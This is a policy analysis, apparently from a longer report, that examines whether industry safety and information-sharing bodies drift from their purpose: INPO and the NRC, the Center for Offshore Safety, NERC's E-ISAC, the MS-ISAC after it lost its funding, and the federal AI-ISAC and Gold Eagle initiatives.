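Around 2016, when cheap natural gas was making some reactors unprofitable, NEI began leading an industry drive, *Delivering the Nuclear Promise*, to cut generating costs by 30 percent. The danger for INPO was that members who wanted savings would also want easier inspections.

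INPO did change its evaluations around this time. *New INPO evaluation process pilots at Prairie Island* (USA Communications, 2019) describes a 2019 pilot that put the full team on site for one week instead of two. The team spent the second week in Atlanta, and a smaller group returned in the third to check the findings. Bradshaw (2021), a union representative, described a two-week visit by 20 evaluators at another plant two years later, which suggests that INPO was not simply doing less. INPO's staff, including people on loan, fell from about 400 in 2011 to about 360 in 2026, while the number of American reactors also fell.

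The safety record shows little sign of harm. *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026), an NRC staff paper, reports that events that could have led to a serious accident fell by about 60 percent over 25 years. Emergency shutdowns since 2020 have averaged about half their 2000–2004 level, despite a slight recent rise. The industry's equipment and the NRC's methods changed over the same period, so these trends cannot show how much INPO contributed.

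Reliability was always part of INPO's mission, and it has commercial value. According to a 1998 MIT study cited in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. Place put the cost of recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown at about $10 million. Utilities can therefore follow much of INPO's advice out of self-interest, but not when a safety repair costs more than it saves.

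INPO has recently moved closer to a competitiveness goal. It has a New Nuclear Growth Strategy, advises utilities on getting more power from existing reactors, and is working with a national laboratory on a federal goal of adding 5 gigawatts by 2030. Place argues that safety advice matters more during expansion, which brings new workers and distracts managers. This defence is fair as long as INPO's evaluations do not suffer.

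INPO sorts plants into four categories by how much attention they need, and wants 90 percent of them in the category that needs the least by 2030, up from just under 70 percent. This target needs watching because INPO could meet it through more generous grading instead of improvement at the plants, and few outsiders would know.

### The overhaul of the regulator

The bigger change has been at the NRC. A 2024 law, the ADVANCE Act, told the agency to make its inspections more efficient, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered it to cut unnecessary burdens. In March 2026 the commissioners approved changes that, with others already under way, reduce routine inspection hours by 38 percent. According to King's paper, a typical two-reactor site previously received 2,012 hours a year, so about 1,250 would remain. Security inspections fall by about half, according to a summary by the law firm Morgan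 Lewis, *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026).

None of this work formally moves to INPO. The NRC's staff justified the cuts by citing the industry's improved record, and the agency will keep at least two resident inspectors at every operating plant. In *Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014*, Marzano (2026) nevertheless warned that the changes mean "greater reliance on licensees to identify and correct deficiencies" and asked for a review of the NRC's agreement with INPO. The final decision, *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026), schedules that review after an assessment due in December 2028. Crowell insisted that INPO's work could complement independent inspections but not replace them.

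Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, has defended the cuts by pointing to the industry's safety culture, and told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". But Peach Bottom suggests that intrusive inspections are not enough without a regulator behind them.

Critics have long worried that the NRC relies too heavily on the industry. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the watchdog POGO, quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". But the agency closed Peach Bottom that same year, so it was still prepared to act.

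In October 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission sent a special inspection team to the Dresden plant in Illinois after a corroded battery connection broke during maintenance (gHale, 2026, *Special Inspection Ordered for IL Nuclear Plant*). The battery belonged to a backup system for shutting the reactor down safely. The operator's routine checks had missed the damage. Other plants had already had similar problems, and INPO exists to pass on lessons like these.

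Crowell was concerned that the NRC's attention is moving elsewhere. Investigators of Three Mile Island found that the NRC had become too preoccupied with licensing new plants to watch the ones already running. The March decision calls for training inspectors to work on licensing "as the agency's resource focus shifts from oversight to licensing". *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that the NRC is also rewriting its rules for existing and new reactors to remove outdated requirements. INPO's job is to push utilities beyond what the law requires, so more will depend on INPO if the law requires less.

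### Secrecy

The main criticism of INPO is that the public cannot see its findings. People living near a plant rated 4 cannot find out, although the insurer and the chief executives of other utilities know the rating. At Peach Bottom, INPO put its most serious warnings in private letters to the company.

The argument for keeping INPO's reports secret is that plant managers would otherwise be slower to admit mistakes, which could appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit, and inspectors might tone down their reports. A federal appeals court gave this argument some support in 1992, when it ruled that the NRC could withhold INPO reports from Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group that had sued for them. The court's reasons included protecting the flow of voluntary information. The NRC has released some old evaluations, and NRC (2020) lists several from 1982 and 1983.

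The reply is strongest when the regulator publishes its own findings, because the public then has another source. The 2026 changes weaken that source as well. The NRC has raised the threshold for recording minor problems, and Crowell noted that some problems that used to appear in public inspection reports will now appear only in the companies' internal records. Marzano asked that the public reports include the companies' corrections of problems that NRC inspectors find.

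### Reactor startups

INPO's membership rule now faces its hardest test since the 1980s. Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs, but dozens of new companies want to build reactors, and many see INPO as more red tape. In April 2026 Camacho reported that, of the nine companies in a Department of Energy pilot programme, only Natura Resources had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. An adviser to Aalo Atomics, another of the nine, said it was too early to commit before the NRC had decided how it would oversee small reactors.

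Startups also have more to lose by sharing than the old monopolies did. They compete for investors and want to protect their designs, so INPO is negotiating confidentiality agreements with some of them. Some startups plan to build under the Energy Department's authority instead of an NRC licence. In January, Place said INPO had not decided how to deal with them.

In July 2026, TerraPower, which is building a sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming, became the first advanced reactor company to join INPO. Insurers may lead others to join, because they use INPO's standards when deciding whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge. A company that can get insurance without joining could stay out, and an accident at its reactor would still hurt every member utility.

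## The Center for Offshore Safety: a safety body inside a trade association

On April 20, 2010, the Macondo oil well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling in the Gulf of Mexico. The explosion killed 11 workers, and more than four million barrels of oil escaped. The government halted all deepwater drilling, which idled rigs whose owners had nothing to do with the accident. Oil companies were now in the same position as nuclear utilities after Three Mile Island, and they came under pressure to found their own equivalent of INPO.

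Much of that pressure came from the oil spill commission that studied INPO as a possible model. President Obama had appointed it a month after the blowout. In its January 2011 report, the commission blamed mistakes by BP, Halliburton and Transocean, but said these put the safety culture of the whole industry in doubt. Crews had lost control of a well in 79 accidents in the Gulf between 1996 and 2009. The commission wanted stronger regulation but thought that regulation alone would not be enough.

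### The case for an institute outside API

The commission urged the chief executives of leading oil companies to create a private safety institute and fund it adequately. The institute would audit companies' operations and judge how seriously their managers took safety. Members would compare their records at annual meetings, much as utility chief executives hear one another's INPO grades, and might have to report their audit scores to their insurers. After five years, an outsider would evaluate the institute. If it had made drilling safer, the regulator could then require any company that wanted to drill to join.

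The commission also insisted that the institute be "separate from API or any other advocacy or trade association". The American Petroleum Institute (API) writes many of the industry's technical standards and is its main lobbyist. In a passage of the full report reproduced in ThinkProgress' *Spill Commission*, the commissioners wrote that API's reliability as a standard-setter was "compromised by its role as the industry's principal lobbyist". They wrote that API regularly resisted rules that regulators thought would make drilling safer, because the rules might also make it more expensive.

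In 1991, according to Oil Change International's *API is compromised says Deepwater report*, API asked the regulator to hold off while it developed its own offshore safety standard. API did produce a safety management standard, Recommended Practice 75, but it was voluntary until after the blowout. According to Scientific American's *Safety First*, the commission thought that API's standards tended towards the "lowest common denominator" and that this also weakened federal rules, because the Interior Department relied on those standards.

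API rejected the diagnosis. Facing South's *The challenge of reforming the oil industry's safety culture* (2011) reported that API spokesman Erik Milito said judging a whole industry by one accident did a "disservice" to people committed to safety. ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions* reported that the National Ocean Industries Association, another trade group, also opposed the finding that the problems were industry-wide. These replies illustrate the commission's point, since a lobbyist has to defend its members just when a safety body should be criticising them.

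### A center within API

The industry created a safety body in 2011, the Center for Offshore Safety, but put it inside API. API's president, Jack Gerard, promised a programme relying on "independent, third-party auditing and verification", according to ISHN's *Petroleum industry to create Center for Offshore Safety* (2012). Gerard had earlier run the American Chemistry Council, which also kept its safety programme in-house.

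The arguments for this arrangement were largely practical. According to the National Academies' *Changes in Offshore Safety Since 2010* (2023), the center could use API's offices and administrators, which left more of its money for safety work. It belongs to API's technical side, which API organises separately from its lobbying. API already had the committees that revised Recommended Practice 75, which was to be the center's main text. A less flattering reason was probably that API's members had little cause to pay for an independent institute that could contradict API in public.

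The center has its own board and director. Charlie Williams, who came from the industry, ran it from 2012 until 2020, when Russell Holmes, a retired Coast Guard captain, took over (Siciliano, 2020, *Q&A*). Holmes had spent nearly three decades in the Coast Guard, which is one of the offshore industry's regulators.

The center's dues initially limited its membership. API members had to pay dues to both API and the center, while other companies paid according to their size. Around 2021 the center dropped its dues for API members and set a flat $5,000 for everyone else, according to Hart Energy's *Safety First, Safety Always*. Several companies then joined, including Apache, Arena Offshore and EnVen. The change presumably also made the center more dependent on API's general budget, because its largest members no longer pay it directly.

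### Approving the auditors

A federal rule extends the center's influence well beyond its members. Soon after the blowout, the government required every offshore operator to have a safety and environmental management system based on API's formerly voluntary standard. The system sets out how a company identifies hazards, trains workers, maintains equipment and controls changes to its plans. An accredited outside firm must audit it every three years, covering at least 15 percent of the company's production and drilling assets.

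The center accredits the audit firms and publishes audit methods that anyone can use for free. Williams said in Oil & Gas Journal's *Center's director responds to NAS report on improving offshore safety* (2016) that "essentially, every SEMS audit has used our tools and methodology" (SEMS stands for safety and environmental management systems). The companies send the audit results to the government, which until 2026 meant the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE).

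The center approves the auditors who check a company, but unlike INPO, it does not send its own team or give a grade that other chief executives would see.

BSEE reviewed the first three rounds of audits in 2020, and the National Academies' *Available Empirical Indicators of Offshore Industry Risk Profile* (2023) summarizes the main results. Auditors noted good practices in 40 of 52 audits, and the quality of the audits was improving. Companies in deep water averaged 5 deficiencies, compared with 11 for those in shallower water, which tend to be smaller and use older equipment. About half the deficiencies arose because a company did not consistently follow a sound written procedure. Companies had to send BSEE a plan for correcting each deficiency, but the plan did not have to address the underlying cause.

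### What the incident figures leave out

Since 2013 the center has also collected incident reports from its members. The most serious category covers deaths, events that injure five or more people, losses of well control, damage of $1 million or more, large oil spills and major leaks of hazardous material. Members reported 4 such incidents in 2019, 14 in 2020 and 10 in 2021. The National Academies considered these figures a poor guide to the risk of another Macondo because they combine workplace injuries with failures that could destroy a rig. For example, a year with two fatal falls could look worse than a year with one narrowly contained blowout.

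It is also easy to read too much into good years. On API's blog, Green (2015), in *Making Offshore Operations Even Safer*, celebrated the "three zeroes" in the center's first annual report. Members had no deaths, no losses of well control and no large spills in 2013. But major offshore disasters can be decades apart. After several in the 1970s and 1980s, the industry went 20 years without one before the Montara blowout off Australia in 2009 and Macondo the next year.

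Holmes, the center's director, made a stronger claim in 2025, writing that sharing lessons was producing "measurable reductions" in incidents and that 2023 was the fourth consecutive year of decline in serious ones. This is hard to reconcile with the jump from 4 to 14 in 2020, unless Holmes was counting from that peak or using a different category. Without a comparison group, the center's effect also cannot be separated from the effects of new federal rules or better equipment.

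Bud's Offshore Energy, a blog by a former federal offshore official, criticized the center after comparing its figures with the government's. Between 2020 and 2024, 12 people died in occupational accidents in American offshore operations, but the center's reports included 3 of them. The center reported no deaths for 2022, although five workers died that year, four of them in a helicopter crash on a platform.

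Most of the gap comes from the center's limited membership. At least six of the nine missing deaths happened on facilities run by companies outside the center. The blog also found a 2024 death that occurred during work for a member and should have been included. Members did 78 percent of the industry's offshore work that year, but only two drilling contractors had joined. Transocean, which owned the Deepwater Horizon, was not a member, and neither was Cox, the company with by far the most violations in 2024.

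Some of the worst offshore firms have not joined the center, whereas the worry about Responsible Care was adverse selection, in which poor performers are the most likely to join. Membership is therefore a good sign about a company, but the center has the least contact with the operators that most need its help. Cutting the fee may bring in small companies that could not afford to join, but it gives companies with poor records no new reason to want to.

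### The 2016 review and later verdicts

In May 2016, about when the commission's five-year evaluation would have been due, the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, published a study of safety culture in the offshore industry. They called the center a "strong, positive step" but said it was not independent, because it was part of API, whose job included advocacy. They recommended separating the two and making membership in the center a condition of working offshore, for contractors as well as operators. This was partly a matter of trust, since many trade associations have safety in their charters but mainly promote their members, and some had opposed earlier efforts to make offshore work safer.

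Williams replied that the center had already started many of the programmes the study recommended, and that non-members could use its tools too. "We'd love for everybody to be a member," he said. This was a fair answer on access to the center's work, but it did not address the argument about independence, since a company can download an audit guide without anyone pressing it to improve.

By 2023 the National Academies had softened their tone. They described the center as "not fully independent" of API and noted that membership was still voluntary, but credited it with keeping its overheads low. Their *Summary of Chapter Conclusions* (2023) counted the center's creation among the real improvements since Macondo. However, they found no sign of an industry-wide effort to strengthen safety culture, which was one of the main things the commission had wanted its institute to achieve.

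The Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents, took a more favorable view. In 2014 it asked API for a standard setting minimum requirements for managing the equipment and tasks that prevent major accidents. Messer (2025) reports in *Board Action Report* that the board closed that request in June 2025, accepting the fourth edition of Recommended Practice 75 and the center's work as an adequate alternative. The board wrote that the value of this work "cannot be understated", presumably meaning "overstated". But as of 2023 federal rules still relied on the third edition, and the National Academies found the fourth vague about human error.

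### Whether closeness to API helps

The best argument for keeping the center inside API is that BSEE usually wrote API's standards into its regulations. API adopted or updated more than 250 safety standards after Macondo. If members' reports reveal a recurring fault in crane maintenance, for example, the center's staff can take it to colleagues who write the standards. An outside institute would need years to build such connections. Engineers may also speak more freely in an organisation they already know.

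The center has little power to confront a member. Its one-page "Safety Shares" describe real accidents without naming the company, and members submit their incident figures anonymously. INPO is also secretive, but its members know one another's grades, which gives them information to act on that the center's members lack. Bud's Offshore Energy has called for an independent body to audit companies' reports and name those responsible for the most serious incidents.

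Moving the center out of API would not by itself create that pressure. INPO also has the backing of the industry's insurer and the NRC. Offshore, contractors do 80 percent or more of the work, and the regulator can require safety management systems only from the operators that hire them. An independent center with the same voluntary membership would be freer to criticise, but companies that disliked the criticism could leave. The 2016 proposal was stronger because it combined independence with compulsory membership.

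### A limited mandate from the start

The center is not a good example of mission drift. Its stated purpose is still to make offshore work safer, and it still does this by supporting audits and sharing lessons from accidents. It has not turned to security, although Holmes was the federal maritime security coordinator for the Gulf before taking the job. His 2025 account of the center's recent work covers a corroded pipe that fell during decommissioning and a part that failed during a heavy lift.

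API's publicity contains hints of a competitiveness goal. In an undated statement carried by OE Digital's *API*, the association described the center's goal as balancing the supply of "reliable and affordable energy" from domestic resources with the protection of workers and the environment. But API was serving the industry's commercial interests long before 2011. Apart from the change in fees, which probably tied the center closer to API, there is little evidence that the balance between safety and commercial interests has shifted since then.

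When the center opened, it already fell short of the commission's plan because the industry had left out independence, peer pressure and the prospect of compulsory membership. It therefore had no stronger mandate to drift from. A body that has drifted can sometimes recover by enforcing its charter, but the center would need a new one, which API's members would have to accept or the government would have to impose.

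### The center and its regulator in 2026

The center remains active, and the recent safety record is good. Bud's Offshore Energy counted no occupational deaths in American offshore oil and gas operations in 2023 or 2025. The center is no longer the only place to share incident data. SafeOCS, a confidential reporting scheme funded by the offshore regulator, was still running in 2026. By 2022, companies responsible for about 90 percent of the Gulf's production had committed to SafeOCS, while the center's members accounted for about 60 percent. Federal statisticians run SafeOCS and can legally protect its reports from disclosure in lawsuits, which API cannot do.

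The bigger change was to the regulator. In 2011 the Interior Department separated safety enforcement from the sale of drilling leases, so that the officials who policed the rigs would not also be responsible for raising revenue from them. It reversed that split in 2026. All the functions of BSEE and the leasing bureau now belong to one agency, the Marine Minerals Administration (MMA), according to its *2020-2025 Performance Measures Data Table* (2026). Democrats and environmental groups objected that this undid a key reform of the Macondo years (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). Leading lawmakers had asked for an investigation days earlier (Northey and Stevenson, 2026, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*).

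The danger is easy to overstate, because in 2023 the National Academies knew of no compelling evidence that even the old combined agency had overseen the industry improperly. But the center depends heavily on the government to enforce the audit rule. The center can withdraw its approval from a poor audit firm, and only the government can penalise an operator that ignores audit findings.

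## Information-sharing centers for electricity and for state governments

In May 1998 President Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 63, which set a five-year goal of protecting essential systems such as power, banking and telecommunications from deliberate attack. Private companies owned most of these systems, so the directive encouraged each industry to create an information sharing and analysis center, or ISAC, to study its members' warnings and share them with other members and the government.

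The directive let companies design the centers themselves but suggested the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which learns about outbreaks from doctors and hospitals, as a possible model. An ISAC on this model would have no regulatory or police duties. A company that has just been hacked is unlikely to report the breach to an organization that can fine it for carelessness.

Information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs) were founded for security, so they would drift in other ways. For example, an ISAC might stop reaching the members who most need its warnings, or shape its work to please its funders. The organisation that houses it can also change.

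### From a report to an alert

Suppose a small electric utility notices that someone abroad logged in to an engineer's account at three in the morning. It sends its ISAC the internet address used for the login and a suspicious file from the engineer's laptop. The ISAC's analysts check whether the login was an intrusion, since the engineer may be on holiday. They then search earlier reports and data from members' network sensors for the same address or file. If two other utilities saw either one last week, someone is probably targeting the industry, which none of the three could have worked out alone.

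The analysts remove anything that identifies the utility and write an alert that describes what the attackers do, lists technical traces other members can look for, and recommends defences. A colour code shows how widely recipients may share it. Large members can feed the traces straight into their security software. At a small member, a part-time technician may have to read the e-mail and act on it by hand, so a center serving small members may also monitor their networks around the clock and help after an attack.

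Like an ISAC, INPO shares warnings among its members, as when it tells other nuclear plants about an equipment fault at one of them. But an ISAC has to work faster and more discreetly because a hacker, unlike an equipment fault, may change behaviour once discovered.

### How NERC became a regulator

The electricity industry's ISAC belongs to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a much older organisation that did not originally deal with hacking. In November 1965 a badly set relay in Ontario disconnected a power line, and the resulting overloads cut power to about 30 million people in Canada and the northeastern United States. Utilities founded NERC in 1968 to prevent a repeat. For nearly four decades it wrote grid stability rules that utilities followed voluntarily.

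In August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into overgrown trees after a fault had silenced the alarms in the local control room. About 50 million people lost power. American and Canadian investigators found that companies had broken NERC's rules and recommended making the rules binding. Congress did so in 2005 with a law that let the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) choose an organisation to write and enforce reliability standards. FERC chose NERC in 2006, and from June 2007 a utility that broke the standards could face fines of up to $1 million a day.

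NERC had gained the power to do what its founders wanted, so none of this was drift. The same law broadened NERC's job by counting cybersecurity as part of reliability. In 2008, FERC approved NERC's first full set of mandatory cybersecurity standards. The standards require companies to identify their critical computer systems, control who can reach them, vet and train staff, and prepare for recovery after an attack.

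Utilities now face 12 such standards, according to PolicyRisk's summary of a 2026 FERC notice. FERC estimated that the paperwork alone takes companies 833,369 hours a year, the equivalent of about 400 full-time jobs, and costs them $64.4 million.

Cybersecurity is a big part of NERC's work, but it is closer to the founding purpose of preventing blackouts than guarding against thieves would be. Hackers can cause blackouts, as they did in Ukraine in December 2015, when they cut power to roughly 225,000 customers. A charge of drift would also need evidence that NERC had neglected ordinary causes of blackouts, and it has continued to work on those. After a freeze left millions of Texans without power in February 2021, NERC wrote binding standards for preparing power plants for cold weather.

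### What NERC's growing budget buys

NERC gets most of its money from assessments, compulsory charges that utilities pass on to their customers. In July 2026, three groups that speak mainly for publicly owned utilities commented on its draft plan for 2027. According to the American Public Power Association's *Comments on 2027 Business Plan and Budget* (2026), assessments will reach $153 million by 2029, up from $78 million in 2022. The plan raises them by 10.3 percent a year from 2027 to 2029, so the 2026 total would be about $114 million. Part of the increase would refill NERC's reserves.

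The groups did not oppose more spending where reliability and security justified it. They asked NERC to keep the annual increase slightly below 10 percent, which would save only about half a million dollars in the first year. They were more concerned that NERC may be duplicating other organisations' work. They pointed to its investment in better forecasts of grid reliability, which regional bodies are also improving, and its plans to expand threat intelligence and AI security, where federal agencies are also investing.

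Those examples are useful evidence about drift because they involve new money for both security and reliability work at NERC. The total cannot show whether security's share is growing. To find out, a utility would need to compare NERC's spending on its ISAC with its spending on reliability standards and forecasts, and account for security work outside the ISAC, such as enforcing the cybersecurity standards.

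The worry about duplicating federal cybersecurity work is reasonable in principle, but the federal government has recently been pulling back from parts of this field. A utility that relied on a federal service instead of NERC's could end up like the state governments described below.

### The wall inside NERC

In 1998 the Energy Department asked NERC to coordinate the industry's protection, and NERC soon set up the electricity ISAC, now called the E-ISAC. NERC could not yet penalise utilities, so it fitted the directive's description of a center without regulatory duties. Once its standards became binding, NERC was both encouraging utilities to report break-ins and penalising them for lapses that can let intruders in. In 2019 it announced a $10 million penalty for 127 violations of its cybersecurity standards.

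To encourage continued reporting, NERC forbids the E-ISAC's staff to tell NERC's enforcement staff what they learn about possible violations. The E-ISAC also has its own chief executive, but it shares a board with the rest of NERC. Minutes of an April 2026 board meeting list that chief executive, Michael Ball, as NERC staff alongside Howard Gugel, NERC's head of regulatory oversight (NERC, 2026).

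The separation between the E-ISAC and NERC's enforcement staff also has to work alongside a binding rule that makes utilities report certain cyber incidents to the E-ISAC. The center therefore receives legally required reports as well as requests for help.

Moving the E-ISAC out of NERC would settle any doubts about its separation from NERC's enforcement staff. The reason for the move would differ from the reason for putting an offshore safety institute outside API, where the worry is that a lobbyist will be too lenient, whereas utilities have reason to fear that a regulator will be too hard on them. A separate E-ISAC would also lose its claim on NERC's compulsory assessments unless Congress or FERC made another arrangement. Because the center needs steady funding, the present compromise may be the better choice.

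### The Multi-State ISAC loses its grant

The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) serves state and local governments, including school districts, police departments and public hospitals. The Center for Internet Security, a non-profit, runs it. MS-ISAC began in the early 2000s and started receiving federal money in 2005, according to Route Fifty's *'It's not over'* (2026). For two decades, federal subsidies let it offer free membership, which suited small towns that would not have hired a security firm.

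In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security cut $10 million from the funding of the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC). The remaining federal agreement paid for network sensors, a service that blocks malicious websites, and security advisories, according to the Center for Internet Security's *MS-ISAC Membership FAQ*. Route Fifty's *Federal funding runs out for cyber info-sharing center* (2025) reported that emergency funding kept the center running until the end of September, when the agreement also ended. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) reported that $27 million in federal support was at stake that month.

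The Trump administration wanted states to take on more of the burden of protecting infrastructure, but DHS made this harder to do through the MS-ISAC by barring states and localities from spending federal cybersecurity grants on membership fees. An employee of CISA, DHS's cybersecurity agency, told Cybersecurity Dive that the agency was steering local governments towards a grant programme to offset their new costs but had "nothing new" of its own to replace the free services.

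The center then began charging for membership. Its cheapest tier, for bodies with budgets under $25 million, was to rise by $500 to $1,495 a year. A state can instead buy membership for all its public bodies at once. For a state of 15 to 25 million people, this costs $850,000 a year, or $400 to $900 for each body covered, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Upholding U.S. SLTT Resilience with Affordable Services* (SLTT stands for state, local, tribal and territorial).

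StateTech's *States Step Up as MS-ISAC Moves to Paid Model* (2026) reported that eleven states had committed to statewide membership by early February 2026. Most of the other members did not pay. The MS-ISAC had 18,574 members, including all 56 states and territories, on the day the federal money ended. Eight months later, Cybersecurity Dive counted 5,618, about 70 percent fewer, including only 21 states and two territories.

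### Who left and what remains

Washington State left because of a budget deficit, and its departure removed nearly 500 local bodies. Kentucky reviewed its own programmes and decided membership was not worth the price. Connecticut found the money for the first year but was unsure about the next. John Gilligan, who heads the Center for Internet Security, called keeping almost half of the state members a "huge success" given how little time they had to plan.

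Membership probably fell more than use did. Joining had been free, so the old total must have included offices that rarely opened an alert. Thousands of localities neither paid nor cancelled, and the center began removing them in the spring of 2026, starting with those that used few of its services.

The center also kept most of its data. Remaining members still supply readings from about 400,000 devices and nearly 1,100 intrusion sensors, slightly fewer of each than before, and Gilligan maintains that the quality of its warnings has not suffered. However, the center has fewer staff, and new members now get a self-guided website tour instead of a welcome session with a person.

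The bigger loss falls on those who receive the warnings. Towns without a security team gained the most from free warnings and are among the least able to pay for them. Of the 1,592 members in the cheapest tier, only 254 have free or discounted membership. Just over half of the center's remaining members belong because their state pays for them, so one state's budget can decide whether hundreds of towns stay members.

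There are also signs of funders' influence. In September 2025, while the Center for Internet Security was trying to save the grant, Gilligan told Axios that cutting it could undermine the administration's campaign against violent gangs and drug trafficking, because cartels were using cyberattacks. By mid-2026 the MS-ISAC was advertising its work on physical as well as cyber threats. Local governments face both, and a pitch to funders does not prove that analysts have changed what they work on. Mission drift would occur if warnings about cartels began to displace the ransomware alerts that school districts need.

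### Compulsory dues and a revocable grant

NERC and the MS-ISAC both depend on outside funding, but NERC's is much harder to take away. Utilities must pay even if they dislike NERC's work, and its budget changes only through a public process. NERC publishes a draft, the industry comments, the trustees vote and FERC decides whether to accept it, as it did for the 2026 budgets (RTO Insider, *FERC Accepts 2026 ERO Budgets, Approves Waiver*). The MS-ISAC lost its main funder because one department chose not to renew an agreement.

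Kentucky could leave the MS-ISAC if it decided the center was poor value, but utilities must keep paying NERC. Bad spending at NERC could therefore continue for years unless FERC or the trustees stopped it. Tying NERC's spending to measurable results, as the public power groups requested, would partly make up for utilities' inability to leave.

NERC's arrangement would be hard to copy for state governments, because Congress has much less power to make states pay for a federal programme than to make power companies pay. Congress could instead pay for the center, and Senator Mark Warner has drafted a bill that would require the government to resume the funding. A law would be harder to cancel than the old agreement, although Congress would presumably still have to provide the money.

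Gilligan's organisation was spending about $1 million a month of its own money to support the center in 2025. It still provided some subsidies in mid-2026, but Gilligan would not say how long they would continue.

### The law that protects sharing

When a company shares a warning, customers may sue over what it discloses, regulators may treat the disclosure as an admission of fault, and sharing with competitors may raise antitrust concerns. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces these risks by protecting companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats and defences or monitor their networks for attacks. The act also includes protections covering confidentiality, antitrust and regulatory enforcement, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley Rein.

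The Act expired at the end of September 2025, just as the MS-ISAC lost its grant. Congress later revived it until January 30, 2026. On February 1, the next extension was still part of a House spending package, according to Threat Beat's *Cyber information sharing must be fixed* (2026), published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a national security think tank. The Act had therefore probably lapsed a second time, and Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) also counts two lapses. The extension in that package ran to September 30, and DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026) reported that a further one would last until December 11.

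It is hard to know how much sharing stopped during the gaps, because companies rarely disclose that they withheld a warning. Some told reporters they would keep sharing, and others declined to say.

Abolishing a related forum had clearer effects. In March 2025 DHS ended the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, where companies and officials could discuss weaknesses without the usual rules on open meetings. Afterwards, oil and gas leaders refused to give the government a working group's findings on cybersecurity and cancelled a meeting. Larry Clinton, president of the Internet Security Alliance, told Axios that the council's structure was flawed and needed replacing, but DHS had still not launched a replacement nearly a year after ending the council.

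Banks, utilities and other industries want the Act extended through 2035, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*. They hope to attach the extension to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, described a standoff that had lasted more than a year. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) attributed the standoff to Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee and insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech. As of December 5, 2026, the Act was due to expire in six days.

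The Act also matters to bodies that work mainly on accidents, because its protection covers cybersecurity and little else. Companies can rely on it when they share information about a hacker, but not about a design fault that no attacker has exploited. Some industries have separate protection for accident reports, as offshore drilling does through SafeOCS. Elsewhere, a joint body's lawyers will find security the easier subject, which could shift its work toward security even if nobody on the board intends it.

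### The AI-ISAC and Gold Eagle

In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan that proposed an ISAC for artificial intelligence. DHS would lead the AI-ISAC, with help from the Commerce Department's AI standards center and the national cyber director's office, and it would share warnings about AI-related security threats across essential industries. Several leading AI companies had already agreed to share some warnings with each other through their association, the Frontier Model Forum.

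The 1998 directive asked companies to design and run their own centers, whereas the 2025 plan put a government department in charge of the AI-ISAC. At the time, that department was ending its support for the MS-ISAC. The proposal does not seem to have produced a working center. Wiley Rein's September 2026 alert describes federal, state and private ways to share information about weaknesses that AI finds, but the AI-ISAC is not among them.

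By then the government had launched a narrower program, Gold Eagle, which is a clearinghouse for software flaws. The White House announced it in July 2026 under an executive order on AI. Advanced AI models can find such flaws faster than people can fix them, and several teams may report the same one. Gold Eagle collects these reports, checks that the flaws are real, removes duplicates and helps decide which to fix first. It then sends the results to the software's makers through an existing disclosure platform at Carnegie Mellon University. Reports of break-ins still go through other channels.

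Participation in Gold Eagle is voluntary, and the initiative coordinates repairs but does not order them. At the launch, the administration had not said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). The AI company Anthropic was expected to take part. By September, the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War were jointly managing it.

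Geller (2026) reported in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that outside experts thought the government had promised too much but said the clearinghouse could help organisations decide what to repair first. Organisations need this help because they may not have enough staff to repair everything. A hospital with three technicians, for example, cannot install hundreds of patches a week.

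Gold Eagle was founded for security and is too new to have drifted. It is vulnerable, though, because it rests on an executive order that a later president could withdraw as easily as DHS ended the MS-ISAC's agreement, and because it relies partly on CISA, which has lost many of its staff.

Legal protection for companies that share information with Gold Eagle is also uncertain. A cybersecurity lawyer warned in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) that a bank reporting flaws to Gold Eagle could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits. Wiley Rein advised companies to check whether the 2015 Act covers what they plan to share. If the Act does not cover it, or if Congress lets the Act lapse again, they may have to depend on the terms the government writes into its agreements with participants.

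## Underwriters Laboratories: from insurers' test house to listed company

Underwriters Laboratories (UL) sells its safety work to the companies whose products it judges, whereas the centers that share cyber warnings are funded by grants, dues and compulsory charges. UL's mark, the letters UL in a circle, appears on billions of products, and the business that awards it has been publicly traded since 2024. If paying clients and investors pull safety bodies away from their purpose, UL should show signs of it.

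### From insurers' money to manufacturers' fees

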